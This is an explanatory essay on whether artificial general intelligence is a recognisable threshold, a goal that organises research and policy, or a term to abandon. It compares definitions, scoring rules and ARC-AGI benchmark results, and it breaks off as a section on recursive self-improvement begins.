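# Is AGI a single threshold or a goal that organises policy and research?

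## What AGI means and the three ways of treating it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The term distinguishes such systems from narrow AI, which does one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess or checking spelling. People disagree about how to define AGI and whether it already exists. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, are working towards it. Some governments mention it in official strategies, and forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive.

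People who use the term also disagree about what kind of thing AGI is. Some treat it as an event that will happen on a particular day and change a great deal. Others treat it as a goal that helps them decide what to research, fund and regulate, with no single day of arrival. A third group would stop using the term. The disagreement matters in practice because investors, governments and safety researchers can plan to act when AGI arrives only if they expect a recognisable arrival. Otherwise, they have to tie their plans to something else.

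### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He used it for machines that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. This summary comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a scale of "Levels of AGI".

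The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked "strong AI", the phrase then current, because it implied that existing systems were weak, even though one could play chess at champion level. Philosophers also already used it for John Searle's thesis about whether machines can have minds. The book came out in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years after choosing the title.

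The term AGI grew out of frustration with the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. They thought too many were building systems for single tasks, such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided serious researchers from supposedly frivolous ones. She points out that many of the narrow projects later helped advance the field.

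On either account, people first used "AGI" to redirect effort, before anyone had set a level of ability that would count as AGI. Goertzel conceded that no real-world intelligence will be totally general. This history gives some support to treating AGI as a direction, though a term can acquire a stricter meaning than its inventors gave it, and several people have since tried to define AGI more strictly.

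### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues see an advantage in using economic value because it can be measured, but they note that some tasks associated with intelligence have no clear price. They add that the definition seems to require deployment. A system could be technically able to do a job but earn nothing from it for legal or social reasons.

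Google DeepMind's own definition, in the same paper, has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A system is "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks do not count, and a system only has to demonstrate the ability; it does not have to be deployed. Morris and colleagues think this level fits most earlier ideas of AGI. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional", where a system matches the top 1% of skilled adults. The same system could therefore count as AGI under Google DeepMind's definition and fall well short of OpenAI's.

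François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much it practised and how different the new task is from earlier ones. If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other a hundred, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's standard. *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the history of these definitions, explains that Chollet has little interest in the automation of ordinary tasks because he thinks memorisation can achieve it. A system that had learned every existing job by sheer repetition could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Chollet's.

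Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Kanchwala also reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would give a system only what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Very few humans could pass, because the test requires matching the best that human minds have achieved, while Google DeepMind's "Competent" level requires only matching the median skilled adult.

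The choice among these definitions matters because the abilities of AI systems rise unevenly. If they rose together, a system would satisfy all four definitions at about the same time. Instead, a system can be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, which researchers call jaggedness. An early observation of this, Moravec's paradox, was first described in 1988 and holds that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. In a newer example from the jasmi.news essay, AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the letters "r" in "strawberry". In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but lower on most other tasks.

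Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, takes the unevenness as a reason to doubt the whole idea. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, plan badly for the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly. Her objection is weaker against definitions like OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, which count tasks and don't require a single underlying faculty. But those definitions rely on the word "most", which leaves open which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

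### The endpoint, focusing and replacement views

The endpoint view is the view that AGI is a recognisable threshold whose crossing should change what people do. It contains three claims:

- The threshold claim: there is some level of general ability that separates AGI from everything before it.
- The recognition claim: people could tell, at the time or soon after, that a system had crossed it.
- The decision claim: the crossing should change decisions, for instance by bringing a law into force or starting an emergency programme.

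The recognition claim presupposes the threshold claim, and the decision claim has little practical use unless people can recognise the threshold. But someone can believe that a threshold exists and that nobody will notice it, or that people will notice it but needn't act on it.

The usual reason for thinking that crossing the AGI threshold matters is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of it. Third Way, an American think tank, sets out the reasoning in a policy memo. AGI can do any intellectual task that a person can, including improving AI. It could therefore improve itself at least as well as people could, and would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The argument goes back to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, and Gizmodo reprints the central passage. Good, however, began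 from an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, which is a much higher bar than any "most tasks" definition of AGI. The argument also requires skill only at designing AI. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at law or poetry would be enough, so the threshold that matters for self-improvement may not be AGI.

Beliefs about a threshold can also change decisions before anyone crosses it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, consider a point at which theory has advanced enough to provide a clear path to AGI, and a state could greatly shorten the remaining time with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They argue that if governments come to think research has reached this point, their incentives to be open and to cooperate may shift rather suddenly. This supports the endpoint view, because recognising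 a threshold could matter a great deal. It also complicates that view, because the decisive moment would come before AGI, and governments could start the same race even if they were wrong about how far research had advanced.

Holders of the focusing view think AGI is useful as a goal for setting priorities, but that no single moment of arrival matters. Morris and colleagues come close to this view when they make "Focus on the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint" one of their six principles for a good definition. They model their levels of AGI on the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators and engineers discuss self-driving cars without settling when a car is truly autonomous. They want each level of AGI to have its own tests and list of risks. The goal still matters in this scheme because people use it to order the levels and work out what the next one requires. Sam Altman,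 the head of OpenAI, has said that after finishing each system, staff there would ask in what way it was not an AGI. The answer helps them identify what is missing, even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

Holders of the focusing view must deny the decision claim. Many also doubt the threshold claim, but they need not, since one could think that a precise line exists and still hold that preparation should follow the whole approach to it. The jasmi.news essay combines the positions in a typical way. Its author calls AGI a "Schelling point", a point on which people converge without having arranged to, and considers the all-or-nothing picture misleading, but expects to keep saying "building AGI" because the phrase is good shorthand. Authors do not always fit one view. Morris and colleagues emphasise the path, but they also remark that the "Competent" level may bring rapid social change once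 a system reaches it, which is close to an endpoint claim about that level.

On the replacement view, people should drop AGI as a goal or term in favour of more specific ones. The fullest statement is by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that focusing on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and they describe six traps, beginning with the "Illusion of Consensus", in which a shared word hides the fact that people want different things. In *Position*, the slides that go with the paper, they say that contested ideas are a problem only when people ignore the tensions in them, and they think people who talk about AGI do this.

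Supporters of replacement, like supporters of the focusing view, reject the decision claim. They usually reject the threshold claim too, arguing that a word with many meanings doesn't mark a single line. They can still accept a capability threshold, which is a stated level of one particular ability at which a rule or safeguard takes effect, such as a certain skill at finding security flaws in software. They disagree with the focusing view about whether AGI is a good way to order priorities, which is outside the three claims. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher and one of the paper's authors, said in a Tech Policy Press podcast that AGI lacks a concrete meaning but works as a narrative through which people put their own interests first. She therefore accepts that the term influences where effort goes, but objects to the priorities it promotes.

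People sometimes cite a poll in support of replacement. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the authors, wrote in Tech Policy Press in March 2025 that 77% of the experts surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But that preference is not the same as support for replacement, because someone can put acceptable risk first and still find AGI a helpful description of where research is heading.

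Some proposals replace the term "AGI" but are still compatible with an endpoint. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because "AGI" sounds religious and like science fiction to him. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His term defines the threshold by AI's effects on the world rather than by what a system can do.

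### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over AGI conflates four questions: whether the concept has a sharp boundary, whether AI abilities grow smoothly, whether their effects on the world come suddenly, and whether people should tie decisions to the concept.

Whether AGI has a sharp boundary depends on the definition. An exact definition can set a sharp threshold even if capabilities improve smoothly. For example, if AGI means matching the median skilled adult, a system could cross that threshold without any sudden change in its abilities.

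Whether AI abilities grow smoothly can be measured. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked at the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, a figure tracked by the evaluation organisation METR. Length here means the time a person takes to do the task. It had historically doubled about every 210 days, or grown roughly threefold a year, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days, or growing roughly sixfold a year. Greenblatt nevertheless saw no very large jumps. The evidence covers one kind of work up to August 2025, and abilities that grow steadily on one measure could still leap on another.

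A technology's effects on the world also depend on diffusion, its spread into use across firms and institutions. Electricity took decades to diffuse. A laboratory could build a system that meets Google DeepMind's definition of AGI and for some time change very little outside the laboratory, because the definition is based on what a system could do, regardless of how widely it is used.

The answers can differ, as a small example shows. Suppose a program closes a company's monthly accounts in fifty steps, and one wrong step spoils the result. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in about 60% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 95%. If the developers raise the reliability of each step a little every month, the program improves smoothly. But companies have no use for it for a long time, and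 then many of them find it useful within a short period. The program never becomes general, because it only does accounts. A financial regulator could still sensibly require extra checks on any such program that succeeds more than 95% of the time, without taking a position on AGI. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said in 2024 that whether the next model is 90% or 99% accurate changes what kind of product a company can build on it.

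The law on adulthood, by contrast, sets a fixed age for a gradual process. People mature at different rates, but most countries set a single voting age because a common line is convenient. A defender of the endpoint view could argue that legislators might likewise agree on a line for AGI without believing that it marks a natural boundary. The defender would then have to show that this line works better than a set of capability thresholds, which supporters of replacement doubt.

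### The dispute at the end of 2026

At OpenAI's developer conference on 1 October 2024 (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI DevDay*), Altman said he expected a blurry period on a "smooth exponential". According to a transcript by the podcast Latent Space, he thought most people looking back would not agree on when AGI was reached. He made a partial exception for an AI better at AI research than the whole of OpenAI, which would feel to him like an important discontinuity, but added that the smooth curve was probably still the right picture. Altman inferred from smooth growth that people would not agree on a boundary. This inference leaves open how suddenly the effects will come, and his exception concerns the very ability on which the argument from self-improvement depends.

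By January 2025 Altman was calling AGI "a very sloppy term" and preferred OpenAI's five levels to a yes-or-no question, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. In December 2025, Windows Central reported, he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and said that nobody had ever defined it. If AGI had passed, the fact that hardly anyone noticed counts against the recognition claim, although without a definition there was nothing in particular to notice. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a word for the point at which AI outstrips human intelligence, and "This is the moment." Because he runs a company that sells AI, his remarks are weak evidence about the technology. They are better evidence that someone at the centre of the field can describe AI's progress as a gradual curve in one year and as a moment in another.

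Legg, who suggested the term, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that.

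Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, and they mean little unless that level is specified. In 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which sounds much like Legg's forecast. But the Einstein Test corresponds to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expected in the early 2030s. The two DeepMind founders either disagree by some years about the pace of progress or are dating different milestones. Recent timelines have also tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If that pattern holds, anyone who waits until AGI looks close to start preparing will have less time than they expect.

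Legg can forecast AGI without accepting the whole endpoint view. To give minimal AGI even odds by 2028, he needs a line that others can later check, and so something like the threshold and recognition claims, but he does not need the decision claim. Legg also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper that recommends attention to the path over any single endpoint. The two positions are consistent, because one can date a milestone without advising governments to wait for it. In a report on AGI and global risk, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) advises against waiting and holds that the dangers grow as systems gain reasoning ability and autonomy, "rather than hinging on a single technological milestone".

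## Whether anyone could tell when AGI has been reached

The endpoint view needs someone to define the threshold before a system crosses it, and people who check a system against that definition must mostly agree on the result. Several groups have tried to define such a threshold, and AI has improved so quickly since 2025 that systems have already reached the top of one of their tests.

### Levels, test batteries and unfamiliar games

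Google DeepMind's scheme is a grid that rates narrow and general systems separately on six levels of performance. Level 0 is "No AI", for ordinary software such as a calculator. A system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Among narrow systems, Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue "Exceptional" and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, "Superhuman". They rated the chatbots of 2023 only "Emerging" as general systems.

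A system earns a level in the general column only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, which include knowing when to ask a person for help. Autonomy has a separate scale, so letting a system act unsupervised doesn't raise its level. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires autonomy.

Whether a system passes on "most" tasks can depend on which tasks assessors count. Suppose they draw up 100 tasks and a system fails because it matches the median skilled adult on only 48. If they then drop five of the tasks it failed, perhaps because those seem artificial, it passes with 48 out of 95. Morris and colleagues accept that unambiguous ratings will require a standard set of tasks, but they do not supply one, so nobody can simply look up a current model's level.

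Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do specify the tasks. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Ten broad abilities carry 10% each, and narrower abilities divide up each share. The points add up to an "AGI Score", on which 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

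| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. They also lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the much stronger models released since.

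Some of the weights look odd. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat. Odd weights distort scores below 100%, but they don't affect which systems reach 100%, because that requires passing everything. Requiring 100%, however, is too strict. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing and so fall short of a standard meant to describe ordinary educated people. If assessors lowered the threshold to 90% to include such people, the weights would affect which systems pass.

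ARC Prize, the foundation that runs François Chollet's tests of learning efficiency, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, provided the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had only one attempt at a game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a system that stumbles on the solution after thousands of moves does not count as having learned efficiently.

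### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Even if assessors agree on which abilities to test and how to test them, they must choose how to combine the results. Suppose there are ten abilities and a pass mark of 75. System A scores 100 on eight abilities and 20 on the other two, while System B scores 78 on all ten. Both systems pass if the scores are averaged, but only System B passes if every ability must reach 75.

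| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 84, passes | 78, passes |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | about 72, fails | 78, passes |
| Harmonic mean: divide ten by the sum of the reciprocals | about 56, fails | 78, passes |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 20, fails | 78, passes |

System A beats system B on eight abilities out of ten and scores higher on the arithmetic mean, but it fails under every other rule in the table. The right rule depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Mathematics cannot settle which abilities are too important to be offset in this way. Weak memory and planning would keep A from completing a month-long project despite its other strengths, whereas few employers would notice if it were weak at rhythm and sketching.

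Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the same idea to the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. All the rules in the table belong to the family of generalised means, defined for scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p as ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the more a weak ability lowers the result. GPT-5 scored 58% on the arithmetic mean (a point above the total in the original paper), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Strictly, the geometric mean would also be 0%, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.

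Fourati's preferred measure is the average over all values of p from −1 to 1, which came to 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. On this measure system A would score between 71 and 72 and narrowly fail. Fourati argues that a severe weakness can hold back a whole system, and points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% at the time on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier Chollet test, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This support is thin because it rests on very few models, and the range from −1 to 1 is itself a convention. But the calculation does undermine headlines such as "57% of the way to AGI", because the same test results can suggest that a system is over halfway there or has barely started, depending on how they are averaged.

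The percentage is also a poor guide to the time remaining, because some points are harder to gain than others. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that might close the gaps into three kinds: ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts as large as the one that produced today's language models. A ten-point gain could come within months if it needs only ordinary engineering, but might take longer if it needs a new idea.

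### What happened when systems passed a test

AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in 2026. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often identified what one action did but could not turn it into a general rule, or mistook the game for a different one from their training data. ARC Prize's *Results* then list 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 at the start of September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8% on the older ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported that the winning entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on that test.

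The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored up to 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on. OpenAI's researchers had been puzzled by the low scores because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

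Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that software built for the test is off limits but general settings that any customer can use are fair. That rule is reasonable, but it still leaves one model with two scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's settings and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 97.5% to 49.8%. If AGI were declared at 90%, Astra and Argon would therefore both have qualified with their providers' settings but not in the standard set-up.

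Whether GPT-6 Astra performed "as efficiently as a human" is also hard to settle, because the answer depends on whether one counts actions or dollars. With its provider's settings, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. But people cost less. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while people received about $13 per game they attempted.

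Even so, ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted afterwards that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This caution is sensible, but it means the test can only show that a system falls short of Chollet's definition, as one that cannot learn a simple game clearly does. The foundation now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas. Each new test helps to measure the remaining gap, but the endpoint view requires a test that could show the gap has closed.

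### Why definitions by impact, internals and behaviour run into trouble

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no one will devise a better test. In 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that people expect AGI to be as observable as the first nuclear explosion, which left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. They sort definitions of AGI into three families, based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and argue that each family has a fatal flaw.

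OpenAI's definition is one of those based on impact. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it potentially very useful, since an AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would certainly matter. But whether an AI does so depends on the world as well as the system. No AI, however capable, can do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people. Google DeepMind's definition tries to avoid this problem by not requiring deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will know what a system could do until it is in wide use, because a laboratory cannot reproduce the complications of real workplaces. Their argument is strongest for jobs that depend on other people's permission or cooperation. For work done entirely on a computer, a company can give the system real assignments and check the results.

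Some definitions of AGI depend on whether a system truly understands, reasons or learns as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe these qualities, so they test behaviour instead, and developers then build systems that pass the tests without having the qualities. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Morris and colleagues leave internal processes out of their definition because they think that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it can think, and matters more for judging its effects.

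Most definitions rely on behaviour in controlled tests. The objection is that developers optimise for whatever a test measures, so their systems can do well on it without being useful elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial counterexample, since the decisive settings were not designed for it and the foundation does not make all its games public. Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that success in a closed game doesn't establish usefulness outside it. Tests can also understate what a system can do, which their essay does not stress. GPT-5.6 scored in single figures on the games while solving hard problems in mathematics.

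Tools also make it hard to tell whether a system has reached AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a language model that plays chess badly but can download a chess program and use it to win every game. Whether the model is superhuman at chess depends on whether the definition allows downloads, and few definitions mention them.

They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, once its effects had become clear. This follows if, as they believe, AGI matters because of its effects. Someone might instead care only about the system's abilities, perhaps because a highly capable system could be dangerous before it is widely adopted, and would then have less reason to wait.

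### Claims that AGI has already arrived

As AI systems have improved, experts have not converged on whether any of them is AGI, though they should have if people could recognise AGI by looking at it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of the day were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and carry out many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough if a system is often wrong. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen declared it AGI, while other observers saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who disagree in this way have different kinds of work in mind, and that general ability turns into useful products much sooner in some fields than in others.

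The most prominent claim that AGI has been reached appeared in Nature in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) answer yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, Nature invited the four to write the piece, which followed a year of discussion among them.

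They assume that people have general intelligence. Since no person excels at everything, they argue, it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. They then list what language models had done, and Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces part of the list. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Models had also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians prove theorems. Faisal mentions later evidence, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude.

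The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", as if the two were the same. This is a fair point, because some definitions of AGI are much stricter than anything we would ask of a person. An ordinary adult has general intelligence in the everyday sense but doesn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The post concludes that the larger problem is the question itself. Another possible objection is that judging humans and machines only by their outputs treats both as black boxes, even though engineers built the language models and know their basic operating principles. That objection matters if AGI means having a mind like ours, but it has little force against definitions that concern only what a system can do.

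J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business innovation, offers a more systematic way to compare such claims. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, presents a framework called DAF-AGI. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether people can turn it into a test with an agreed outcome
- whether it requires breadth across different fields
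- whether it states the role of autonomy
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones does not add the ratings into one number, because that would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose.

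The framework's main demonstration takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts, using evidence available up to 2025, were as follows:

| Kind of definition | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
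| Economic | Paid work that AI can take over | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels | Depth and breadth of ability | Not AGI, only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | The full profile of human abilities | Not AGI |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Not AGI |
| Deflationary | Rejects a single definition | No verdict |

The claim holds under only one kind of definition, and that kind rates lowest in the comparison because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones also finds an unstated change of standard in the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match "a well-educated adult" across the whole profile, but the claim applies that phrase to a selection of tasks.

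Several of these verdicts are already out of date. The skill-acquisition verdict relied on the winning score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. The levels verdict relied on ratings of chatbots from 2023. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, so other assessors might disagree with individual ratings. But the main finding does not depend on any particular score, because definitions that count different things can still give different verdicts on a system when the evidence about it improves.

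Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that this has become a problem only recently. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Twenty years ago every AI system was far outside the cloud, so the word indicated roughly the right direction and differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's best systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others. One person can hear "AGI" and think of o3 with web search, while another thinks of AI that could run civilisation without humans. Toner wants to replace the word with more specific milestones.

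The picture of AGI as a cloud of definitions fits the record well. It explains how serious people could announce AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others thought it a decade or more away, without anyone being careless about the facts. They could be using different definitions. It also suggests that the argument should end once a system meets every definition in the cloud, because there would be little left to dispute.

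### What can be said for the threshold

Defenders of the endpoint view can reply that vague words often have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet some men are plainly bald. Similarly, a calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that did every cognitive task as well as the best experts clearly would be. So vagueness alone does not make AGI unrecognisable. But the recognition claim allows only a short delay between reaching AGI and recognising it, and a clear case may come years after systems entered the borderline range.

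A more ambitious defence draws on the philosopher Richard Boyd's proposal that biological species and many other natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters: groups of traits that occur together because some underlying mechanism keeps them together. No single trait is essential, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. If general intelligence is a cluster of this sort, nobody needs an exact checklist to recognise it. Human intelligence fits the description fairly well, since studies cited by Fourati have found that people who do well on one broad mental ability tend to do well on the others. GPT-5 did not fit, because it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The proposal could still be useful as a research question. If the abilities of successive models began to rise together, and to fail together when something interfered with the system, that would be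 evidence that a natural kind had formed, whereas steady gains on separate tests would not.

Staged levels can also show when a disagreement is about words. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, a person who thinks AGI has arrived and one who thinks it is far off may find that the first means "Competent" and the second "Exceptional". They can then discuss what a system at each level can do. It is still hard to say where each level begins, because "most tasks" is as unclear at the 90th percentile as at the 50th, but with five boundaries, misplacing any one of them matters less.

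Jaggedness does not blur the threshold if AGI is defined as expert-level performance on all cognitive tasks. This is the minimum rule from the earlier example with a very high pass mark. One clear failure is enough to show that a system is not there yet, so assessors don't need to average its scores or weigh one ability against another, though people may still argue about which tasks belong on the list. The definition is coherent, and it is probably the best available description of the far side of the cloud. But it has two drawbacks. No human being meets it, since nobody is an expert at everything, and a system could transform mathematics or warfare and still not qualify because it fails at some minor skill.

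People who want an earlier line would have to agree on one in advance, as legislators do with the voting age. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, the agreement would have to specify the tasks, the tools and settings the system may use, the people to compare it with, the rule for combining scores, and who may change any of this later. It would also have to name a judge, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they wrote an expert panel into their contract in 2025. People could then tell when a system had crossed the line, but they would need separate evidence that crossing it changes anything important.

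## Whether reaching AGI would bring a sudden change

AI development could have a tipping point even if AGI is a vague concept. Nobody can say exactly how many cases of a disease make an epidemic, but an outbreak grows if each sick person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one. Similarly, people might never agree on which system was the first AGI, yet AI progress might begin to speed itself up at some level of ability.

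The best reason to expect a sudden change is recursive self-improvement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether it could cause an "intelligence explosion", an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research.

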